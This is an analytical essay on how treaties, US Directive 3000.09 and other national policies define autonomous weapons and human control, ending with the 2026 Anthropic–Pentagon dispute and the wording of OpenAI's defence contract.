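Directive 3000.09, like the Geneva definition, defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do by itself after activation, but it doesn't mention loss of life. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The word "intended" makes the classification depend on purpose, a test the Geneva group declined to adopt. Anduril's Altius might therefore count as autonomous under the Geneva definition because of what it can do, but as semi-autonomous under the directive because of how its owner means to use it.

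The directive has the same problem with scattered tanks. It gives a "particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group, but according to Just Security, it doesn't explain how tightly bound such a group must be.

The Department of Defense also applies the directive to semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. This broad coverage restricts the department little, because the directive bans nothing. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). CSIS notes that cyber weapons don't need the senior review. The directive also doesn't apply to the CIA, which Human Rights Watch describes as an active user of armed drones.

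Britain's Ministry of Defence used to define autonomous weapons much more narrowly, as systems that could understand higher-level intent and direction. The Congressional Research Service (2021) describes definitions of this kind as requiring human-level cognition. Under that definition, Britain could renounce autonomous weapons and still keep every Phalanx gun in its fleet. The definition also fits the technology less well as AI improves. AI agents can now turn a general instruction into a plan, so a weapon built around one might count as autonomous, while a simpler drone that attacks the wrong vehicle would not.

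In a 2022 paper to the expert group, China described a category of "unacceptable" weapons. These weapons are lethal, run without human control for their entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A maker could avoid the category by adding an off switch if a weapon must meet all five criteria. If each criterion independently applied to half of all autonomous weapons, all five would apply to only one in 32. The true share is probably much lower, since few armies want a weapon that they can't stop and that kills regardless of target. IHL already prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on this category would add very little.

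| System and use | Directive 3000.09 | Paragraph 25 | Older British definition | China's "unacceptable" category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous | In, unless "selecting" requires reasoning | Out | Out |
| Harpy hunting any hostile radar in an area | Autonomous | In | Out | Out |
| Altius with an operator approving each strike | Semi-autonomous | Arguable: capable of acting alone, but a human intervenes | Out | Out |
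| Missile fired at one chosen radar | Semi-autonomous | Out | Out | Out |
| Software that ranks targets for a commander | Out | Out, unless it operates together with a weapon | Out | Out |

### Three ways out of a definition

The easiest way to keep a system outside the definition is to add a token human step. Paragraph 25 covers only systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so giving a person one of those functions is enough. Sari describes the objection that, if "selecting" means final approval, a system would fall outside the definition even when a person rubber-stamps every target it proposes. The July 2024 draft addressed this by expressly covering systems that need "only nominal human input after activation", and Article 36 welcomed the sentence as protection against bad-faith readings. The December 2025 draft had no such sentence.

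The capability test closes part of the gap, because a system whose software can skip the approval and fire anyway is still capable of acting alone. But an owner could build the weapon so that it can't fire until somebody presses a button, and then argue that it falls outside the definition however little attention that person pays. A definition can't settle how carefully operators consider such approvals, because that is a question of evidence.

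Sari would return to "select and engage", with "select" read to include identification and every other choice leading to an attack. A lawyer would then ask which of those tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the machine. This test would make it harder to present a person's unexamined approval of a machine's choice as human selection, although an outsider would need a detailed account of how the system works to apply it.

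An owner can also split the functions across a network. If a surveillance drone identifies a vehicle, a server selects it and an ordinary missile hits it, each supplier can truthfully say that its own product doesn't do all three. A contract that mentions only "an autonomous weapon" may well cover none of these products. Suppliers would find that argument harder to make under the Geneva phrase "operating together", which covers the combination. CSIS would go further and treat the AI-enabled "kill chain", the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right.

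The last way to avoid a clause is to call the system decision support. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded that the characterization in the group's rolling text would not cover such software, even though some people think it raises similar legal and humanitarian concerns. Sari distinguishes weapons from decision support by their physical effects. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references intelligence, for example to confirm that a suspect's telephone is at a particular address, and then generates an alert. At least one human decision comes between the alert and a bombing. The August 2024 draft might have covered Habsora because it extended to systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", but the group had dropped those words by November.

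Whether software counts as part of a weapon can depend on what it is connected to. Sari classes Anduril's Lattice as decision support because it combines sensor data into a picture of the battlefield for people to use. Just Security describes Altius drones that coordinate through Lattice to recognise and track targets. So Lattice may only inform a commander in a headquarters, but in the field it may be one of the components "operating together" with a weapon. Drafters who want to regulate target-ranking software would do better to write a separate duty for it than to stretch the definition of a weapon to cover everything that informs an attack, which could include maps.

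### The case for a narrower definition

The Phalanx entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. Navies use systems like it mainly against missiles and aircraft, where there are few civilians. Governments that favoured a cumulative definition wanted to avoid banning or regulating weapons they already use lawfully. In March 2026 some delegations gave fire-and-forget and homing missiles as examples of weapons that a loose definition might cover.

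Their concern is reasonable, especially if the clause requires human approval before every strike. In negotiations, governments may also insist on weaker duties for every weapon if the definition covers weapons they are determined to keep. Those weaker duties would then apply even to the weapons that worry everyone else. The American directive covers a wide range of weapons but imposes permissive duties, and a treaty could end up the same way.

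But drafters can define autonomous weapons broadly and still protect missile defences by writing an exception for guns that defend crewed ships against incoming missiles. The December 2025 draft allowed for something like this, since it mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" in future. Such an exception is clear about what it permits because it specifies the target and the setting, whereas a narrow reading of "selecting" has no such boundary. If the Phalanx doesn't select its targets because it only matches sensor readings to parameters that people have set, then a drone that searches a town for trucks doesn't select its targets either.

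## Control, judgement and responsibility in national policy

Once a definition covers a weapon, what a human has to do depends on whether the policy requires control, judgement, oversight or responsibility. Governments have used all four terms, and officials sometimes use them interchangeably.

Suppose an army has a loitering munition that hunts trucks for an hour and has no radio link after launch. If control means the power to direct or stop a weapon, a duty of control forbids the launch. A duty of judgement may allow it, because the commander could have studied the road and its traffic beforehand. If the munition does have a link and a crew watches its video feed, but nobody studied the road and the crew doesn't know what ordinary traffic there looks like, the launch would breach a duty of judgement but satisfy a duty of oversight, if oversight only means watching. If the crew then goes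 off shift and leaves the munition flying, that breaches the duty of oversight as well, but a duty of responsibility still allows it as long as a named officer will answer for the result.

| How the army uses the munition | Control | Judgement | Oversight | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link after launch; commander studied the road; a named officer answers | Forbids | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
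| Crew watches and can abort; nobody studied the road; a named officer answers | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Crew watches but cannot abort; commander studied the road; a named officer answers | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| No crew, no link and no study of the road; a named officer answers | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| The same, but nobody answers | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

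Responsibility is the weakest of the four requirements and adds little to the law of war, which already holds commanders responsible for unlawful attacks they order. Control and judgement differ in more than strength, because a person can have either without the other. A crew with an abort button can control a weapon without exercising any judgement about the attack. A commander may use judgement in deciding to launch a munition that has no communications link, but can't control it after launch.

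A drafter can change these ordinary meanings by defining the terms. A strict requirement for human control would forbid even artillery shells, so governments that favour the word "control" often count decisions made before launch as control, which brings its meaning quite close to that of "judgement".

### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

Directive 3000.09 uses the word "judgment". It requires the US Department of Defense to design its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this requirement concerns design, a weapon that allows its operator to exercise judgement complies even if the operator doesn't do so. Other paragraphs of the directive partly close this gap. The armed services must certify that training equips operators to exercise this judgement, and anyone who authorises,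 directs or operates such a weapon must act with "appropriate care" and within the law of war.

The directive requires judgement over "the use of force" in general, not over each attack. A stricter reading is very difficult to reconcile with its definition of an autonomous weapon. If "appropriate levels" meant that a human had to approve every attack, no weapon could both fit that definition and comply, and the directive's long procedure for approving autonomous weapons would be pointless.

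Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, likewise explains that the directive requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual US defence bill, quotes this explanation (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

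The department itself has described the policy differently. According to *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official told the news site NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive doesn't contain that phrase. If the official meant that somebody always activates the weapon, the statement is true but gives almost no information about how much that person decides. The official may instead have meant that somebody approves each target, but the directive doesn't require that, and a statement to a journalist doesn't add the requirement.

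A few of the directive's provisions come close to requiring control. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions, or else break off or get further input. Its interface must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also incorporates by reference the department's AI ethical principles, one of which requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

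These provisions are weaker than they appear. The deactivation principle doesn't require a human to shut the weapon down, so software that does so after a sensor fault might be enough. Whoever launches the weapon sets the limits on time and area, so a commander who intends a drone to hunt trucks above a town for eight hours has given it an eight-hour limit. The provision on time and area doesn't forbid that launch, though the law of war may well do so.

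### Which weapons need senior approval

Autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

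In the first round, these officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement and keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and that both the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to "non-targets". They also check that the design minimises failures, that there are plans for testing and for following the AI principles, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. In the second round, they check results instead of plans. For example, the services must by then have demonstrated that the weapon, its interface and the operators' training together allow appropriate judgement, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

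Neither list contains a number. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. That is sensible, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but the officials who decide what risk is acceptable work for the department that wants the weapon.

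The directive exempts four categories from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed platforms, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that select only materiel as targets and defend deployed vehicles or vessels with nobody aboard;
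- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of jamming.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for bases and crewed ships, because it doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massed. An uncrewed patrol boat might therefore have a gun that fires on any approaching craft, and its owner could call this defence. A person would have to supervise the gun, and the requirement of appropriate judgement would still apply, but the senior officials would not have to review it.

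An autonomous weapon designed to select people as targets is not exempt from approval by the senior officials. The directive allows the weapon if they approve it, and the lists they work through contain no separate test for weapons aimed at people.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from those in the original approval and take it outside that approval's scope. Retraining a drone that recognises tanks so that it also recognises utility trucks should probably count. But a series of small software updates could add up to the same change without any one of them seeming substantial. A working group of officials advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks.

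### The waiver

In urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The Department of Defense's 2012 text excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 text has no such exclusion, so the deputy secretary can now waive the rule that senior officials must confirm that a legal review is complete before fielding.

The waiver removes the senior officials' check on whether the armed services have met two duties, but both duties still apply. The services must design weapons that allow appropriate human judgement, and a separate paragraph requires them to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy or modify.

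Congress has required the department to report on how it uses the directive. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defence act for fiscal year 2024 required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the act for fiscal year 2025 required annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

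The notice makes the waiver much easier to check than the rest of the directive. But a department could avoid the notice by deciding that its weapon falls within an exempt category, which requires no waiver. And if its lawyers read "appropriate" more loosely, the department could argue that it had not changed the directive and had nothing to explain to Congress.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

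Officials played down the 2023 revision, with one at the Department of Defense calling it "a clarification, not a major change". The introduction to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), a commentary by the leader of the working group that drafted the original, describes the revision as the first major policy update since 2012. The revision kept the central phrase about judgement but changed several of the provisions around it.

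| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and training | Must "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | Must provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Bounds on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Exempt defence of bases and crewed platforms | Any target except humans | Materiel only, but the weapon may be part of a network and located elsewhere |
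| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | No exemption for lethal weapons | Exempt if an operator supervises and the targets are materiel |
| Armed drone that loses its radio link | Exempt only if its design stops it from choosing new targets | No specific provision; an intended autonomous mode triggers review |
| Waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception |
| AI | No specific provisions | AI principles, requirements for auditable technology and a working group |

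"Sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure", though no amount of testing can ensure how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Removing the rule on lost radio links matters more for checking compliance, because the rule described a specific behaviour that testers could look for by cutting the link and watching the drone. Under the 2023 text, most such drones should still go to senior review, but only if the department acknowledges that it intends them to operate autonomously after losing contact.

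Human Rights Watch accepts that the central phrase recognises the value of human judgement, but criticises the department for missing the chance to clarify the phrase. In 2023 the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons, and none for their use in law enforcement or border control.

### The 2026 order and the bills in Congress

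President Trump's June memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), set a deadline of early September for updating the directive. No revised text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one.

The memorandum requires the update to make the department's adoption of AI "deliberate" and to keep AI systems within the chain of command. It doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force, and uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" only in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. It does require AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An engineer who corrects the software after a drone has hit the wrong truck has taken corrective action, so a requirement of control,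 defined this way, could demand less of a commander than the directive's requirement of judgement.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the update did not worry him much, because the military will want reliable weapons, but that it would be useful for Congress to write the human's central role in the use of force into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would do something similar. According to Liang, it would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" requirement and the existing review process into law, and would also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive. Congress was still negotiating the bill in July.

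"Ultimate human responsibility", as its source defines it, amounts to human control, although "responsibility" sounds like the weakest of the four nouns. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Kelly that supplied parts of the committee's text, defines the phrase as an ability to exercise "informed human agency". This includes understanding the situation in which the weapon operates and being able to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force.

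The bill then qualifies its definition. A human must be able to supervise or intervene "when appropriate given system design", and the department need only meet the design requirements "to the maximum extent practicable". If engineers build a munition without a radio link, the department can argue that supervision isn't appropriate given the design, which could excuse it from a clause meant to restrict how it designs weapons.

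Other parts of the bill are harder to evade. It would require records of targeting data, decision logic and operators' actions that are good enough for a review after the attack. It would also require a certificate from the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation before weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision are fielded, and it contains no waiver. This would give the director's office a good deal of work, but Liang reports that the Pentagon has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds. Another bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, uses a different term in its title. Authority ordinarily concerns who may give an order, not how much that person knows or whether anyone can take the order back.

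### How "meaningful human control" began

In early 2013 the British government assured Parliament that its weapons would always operate under human control. That April, the group Article 36 replied in a paper on British policy that the assurance was worth little until the government explained what kind of control it meant. It called for a legal duty to keep every individual attack under "meaningful human control".

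Article 36 later gave two premises for the phrase "meaningful human control". The first is that most people would find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer has prompted it, without understanding the situation, isn't exercising control in any real sense. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude this kind of nominal approval.

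The original proposal called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. People often omit "individual attacks" when they repeat the phrase, but those words may matter more than "meaningful". A commander who plans carefully and then launches a munition that makes twenty strikes can satisfy a requirement for "meaningful human control over weapons". If the requirement specifies "individual attacks", the commander has to show control over each of the twenty strikes, unless a lawyer can argue that the whole mission was one attack.

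### The American case for "judgment"

The United States objected to the term "control" in a 2018 paper to the expert group in Geneva. It argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgement, if the operator only pressed a button by reflex to approve whatever strikes the weapon recommended. For the United States, what matters is whether the weapon carries out its commander's intentions, and less manual control sometimes helps with that. For example, a homing missile that corrects its own course is more likely to hit the ship the firing crew chose than a missile that nobody can steer well enough by hand.

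The argument shows that control is of little use without judgement. That is a reason to require both, but the United States used it to justify requiring judgement instead of control. A commander who has made an excellent decision may still need to reverse it twenty minutes later, when a bus turns onto the road, and a requirement for judgement alone doesn't guarantee that they can.

The stronger American argument is that human control can't be a universal requirement, because a missile-defence gun may have to fire too quickly for it and an underwater weapon may be unable to communicate with its operator. This is a good reason for exceptions, but a less convincing reason to use the more permissive word "judgement" for every weapon, including a slow drone with a working radio.

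### Arguments over the adjective

The 2018 paper defended "appropriate" as a flexible word because no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon, theatre of war and task. This is true, and the flexibility can make the requirement either looser or stricter. For a weapon that targets people in a city, an honest adviser might conclude that appropriate judgement means a human decides on every attack, which is more than many definitions of "meaningful" would require.

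The word "appropriate" is a problem because it encourages the user to count military convenience as part of the context. The department's leadership has indicated how it might weigh that convenience. Its January 2026 AI strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't interpret the directive, but officials who take the memo seriously will probably find many fast approvals appropriate.

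"Meaningful" is at least as vague, but it refers to the quality of the human's part rather than the circumstances. Suppose an operator has four seconds to approve each target. Under "appropriate", a legal adviser can defend this procedure by saying that four seconds was all the time available in the battle. Under "meaningful", that defence fails, because a shortage of time doesn't show that the operator really decided. The adviser would have to argue that four seconds was enough to understand the target, which might be true in a few cases, such as an incoming missile over open sea.

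This gives "meaningful" a modest advantage, but only if someone other than the adviser hears the argument. However, a clause that applies regardless of circumstances will forbid some weapons that would have saved lives.

Some governments have proposed "sufficient" or "effective" instead. Whether control is sufficient or effective depends on the result it is meant to achieve, so the clause has to specify that result. A clause that requires only enough control to comply with IHL adds little to IHL. If control only has to be effective in hitting the intended targets, an accurate weapon could meet the requirement with very little human involvement.

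### Britain, the Netherlands and France

British policy now uses both "meaningful" and "appropriate". *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy statement, opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. Diplomats have since argued over "context-appropriate" in the UN drafts too. The British wording also uses "involvement", a weaker noun than "control". It requires only that a person takes some part, and because the provision covers the whole lifecycle, that part could come during design or testing.

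Under the statement, involvement could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operational parameters beforehand. A commander who gives a truck-hunting drone a search area and a target profile has set its parameters. Britain could therefore accept much the same weapons as the United States, even though its policy contains the word that campaigners wanted. A separate principle in the same document requires clearly defined means of human control, but the ministry chooses those means.

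The Netherlands went further and adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". Two Dutch advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, recommended it in 2015, and the government broadly accepted their advice. The bodies placed this control in what they called the wider loop, where people choose the kind of target, consider the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon. No one has to approve the individual strike. Sayler describes the American directive in nearly the same way, although the American government calls this judgement rather than control.

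France's limit depends more on how it defines a fully autonomous weapon than on a word such as "control" or "judgement". In an opinion of April 2021, its Defence Ethics Committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as weapons that could change their own operating rules and act outside the chain of command. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, subject to conditions such as human command. The committee's rejection is firm, but it covers machines that few officers would want, and the weapons already in use are permitted.

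### Stricter words for nuclear weapons

American policy on nuclear weapons is much more specific about the human role. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This wording identifies who decides and which decisions are involved, instead of requiring an "appropriate" level of human involvement. Because it covers informing decisions as well as executing them, it also applies to some decision-support software that clauses about autonomous weapons miss.

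In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress included a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a presidential nuclear decision. An inspector can look for such actions in a launch procedure but can't observe judgement, which takes place in somebody's head. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the United States was willing to use the word "control" in the nuclear context. That commitment applies only to the decision, and doesn't require control over a ballistic missile in flight, which can't be recalled after launch.

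Liang reports that the Senate committee's 2027 draft would flatly ban the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It doesn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban in a separate bill. A president could therefore make the launch decision personally, as the draft requires, but choose from a list of targets compiled by AI.

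The stricter wording is easier to accept for nuclear weapons because the decision to use them is rare and already passes through one person, so a government loses little by promising that a human will make it. A requirement for a human decision before every drone strike would affect thousands of attacks and could cause an army to lose battles. But many conventional weapons are neither as fast as a missile-defence gun nor as isolated as a submarine weapon, and for those the directive could also specify who must decide and what they must decide.

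Even the nuclear commitments differ in how easily they can be revoked. A framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, in October 2024, prohibited uses of AI that would remove the human from these nuclear decisions. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which appears to cover the framework. The administration may have kept the prohibition in classified orders. The policy statement in the 2025 act is weaker than the framework's ban, since it provides only that AI "should not" compromise the principle, but it remains law unless Congress repeals it, so a president can't rescind it by memorandum.

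## Contracts that permit "all lawful purposes"

A president can withdraw a policy by memorandum but can't rewrite a contract that way, because the supplier has to agree. An AI company that wants a lasting limit on autonomous weapons might therefore try to put one in its contract. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to keep such a limit, and the Pentagon shut the company out of its supply chain. OpenAI signed a contract that permits "all lawful purposes". Its limit on autonomous weapons is based on law and policy, part of which the Pentagon writes.

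### The terms Anthropic wanted to keep

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial policy and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But the military policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

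In autumn 2025 the company and the department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions, but not the ones on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, turned the demand into a general policy by ordering "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. (The department now also calls itself the Department of War, under an executive order of September 2025 that the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites.)

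From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

### The February deadline

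On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government or its partners. Hegseth warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

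By then, Anthropic had received new contract language from the department. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), the company thought the language made "virtually no progress" on either use. Yet in a post from the same day, quoted by DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the military wanted autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the department was refusing to rule out something it did not want to do. It objected to making the promise, which Hegseth regarded as giving the supplier a veto.

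On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department that day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, but the next morning Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here".

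### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and on 9 March the company challenged each designation in a different court. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Judge Rita Lin suspended that designation in March and set it aside on 27 August. She found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition and that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and officials were still discussing joint work on a newer Anthropic model, Mythos.

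The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority read the act to cover the risk that any person might manipulate a product so as to deny its function. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but the court reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" changes that would stop Claude from performing functions the department considered "contractually authorized and necessary".

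Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the act was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it complains of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California ruling has removed one designation and the other remains in force.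 The department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

These rulings concern how the government may punish a supplier. They don't settle what "lethal autonomous warfare" means or whether the department ever broke Anthropic's terms. But they affect future bargaining over human-control clauses, because a supplier that holds out for stricter wording now risks punishment as well as losing the sale.

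Other companies face the same demand because Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services. Google and xAI also provide models for GenAI.mil. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, but this is only the buyer's account, and it doesn't show what limits the other contracts contain. OpenAI asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, and has published some of them.

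### Following OpenAI's clause to its end

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract language it quotes is narrower. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, but may not use it to "independently direct autonomous weapons in any case where law, regulation ...". The statement prints only excerpts of the contract, so a definition or disputes procedure elsewhere in the contract could change how these words apply.

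The word "independently" already allows nominal human approval, and nothing else in the published clause excludes it. If OpenAI's model picks twenty trucks for a swarm to attack and an officer approves the whole list in four seconds, the department could say that the model didn't direct the swarm independently.

A contract clause that permits "all lawful purposes" doesn't itself require human control, so any such requirement must come from other law or policy. International humanitarian law restricts attacks, and the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it leaves little room for autonomous weapons, but none of its main treaties expressly requires human control over a weapon. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and includes a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets. The clearest US texts on human involvement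 concern only nuclear weapons.

The clause forbids the model from independently directing an autonomous weapon only in cases where some law, regulation or policy requires human control. If no such requirement exists, the clause forbids nothing. The opening permission then applies, and the department may use the model to hunt trucks as long as the hunt is lawful.

A more generous lawyer could argue that a requirement of "appropriate" human judgement is in substance a requirement of human control, so *R* isn't empty. But this reading doesn't make the clause much stricter, because the contract would forbid only what the directive already forbids. A commander who studied the road before launching the drone may have provided the control the directive requires.

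That would still be of some use to OpenAI. The department normally handles a breach of the directive internally, but a breach of contract also gives the supplier grounds to complain or leave. The supplier has no such grounds if the department has properly approved the weapon under its own policy.

The contract also says that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing", as the 2023 directive requires. This sentence governs how the department tests such systems, on the assumption that it will build them.

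The parties wrote a firmer limit on surveillance. After publishing the agreement, OpenAI announced on 2 March that the parties had added a provision against intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". They also recorded the department's understanding that this covers deliberate tracking with commercially purchased data, which the government can otherwise buy without a warrant. Wording such as "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" weakens the provision, but it still states what the department may not do and settles one disputed reading in advance. The amendment didn't change the weapons clause.

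### Does the contract freeze the rules?

A contract clause that takes its limit from another text has to specify which version of that text applies. A static reference means the text as it stood on a fixed date, while a dynamic reference includes later changes. For example, a tenancy agreement that forbids pets "under the house rules of 1 May" uses a static reference. If it says only "under the house rules", the reference is dynamic, and a landlord who can change the rules can also change what the tenant agreed to.

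For the weapons clause, the difference shows only if the requirement of human control changes between signing and use.

| Human control required at signing? | Required when the department uses the model? | Static reference | Dynamic reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Forbids | Forbids |
| Yes | No | Forbids | Allows |
| No | Yes | Allows | Forbids |
| No | No | Allows | Allows |

OpenAI says its models must meet current standards even if the government later relaxes them, because its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the contract's published language, Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law that OpenAI's understanding appears to be incorrect.

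The published wording mostly supports Howard and Versweyveld. The sentence about testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, while the sentence about human control refers to what "law, regulation, or Department policy requires" without a date. A lawyer for the department would argue that the drafters knew how to specify a version, as they did for testing, and chose not to for human control. "Applicable law", in the opening permission, also most naturally means the law in force when somebody uses the model.

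OpenAI could reply that "requires" is in the present tense and that both parties had the policies of February 2026 in mind. Its public statement, issued a day after the agreement, is some evidence of what OpenAI meant but much weaker evidence of what the department meant. A court would want to know what both meant before treating the date as agreed. Adding words such as "as in force on 27 February 2026" would have avoided the argument.

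Even if OpenAI is right, the contract preserves only what existed on that date. For autonomous weapons, that means the 2023 directive, including its exemptions, its waiver and the word "appropriate". A static reference fixes a standard's wording but not how people will apply it. The department could leave the 2023 text unchanged and decide next year that appropriate judgement over a swarm means one decision a day.

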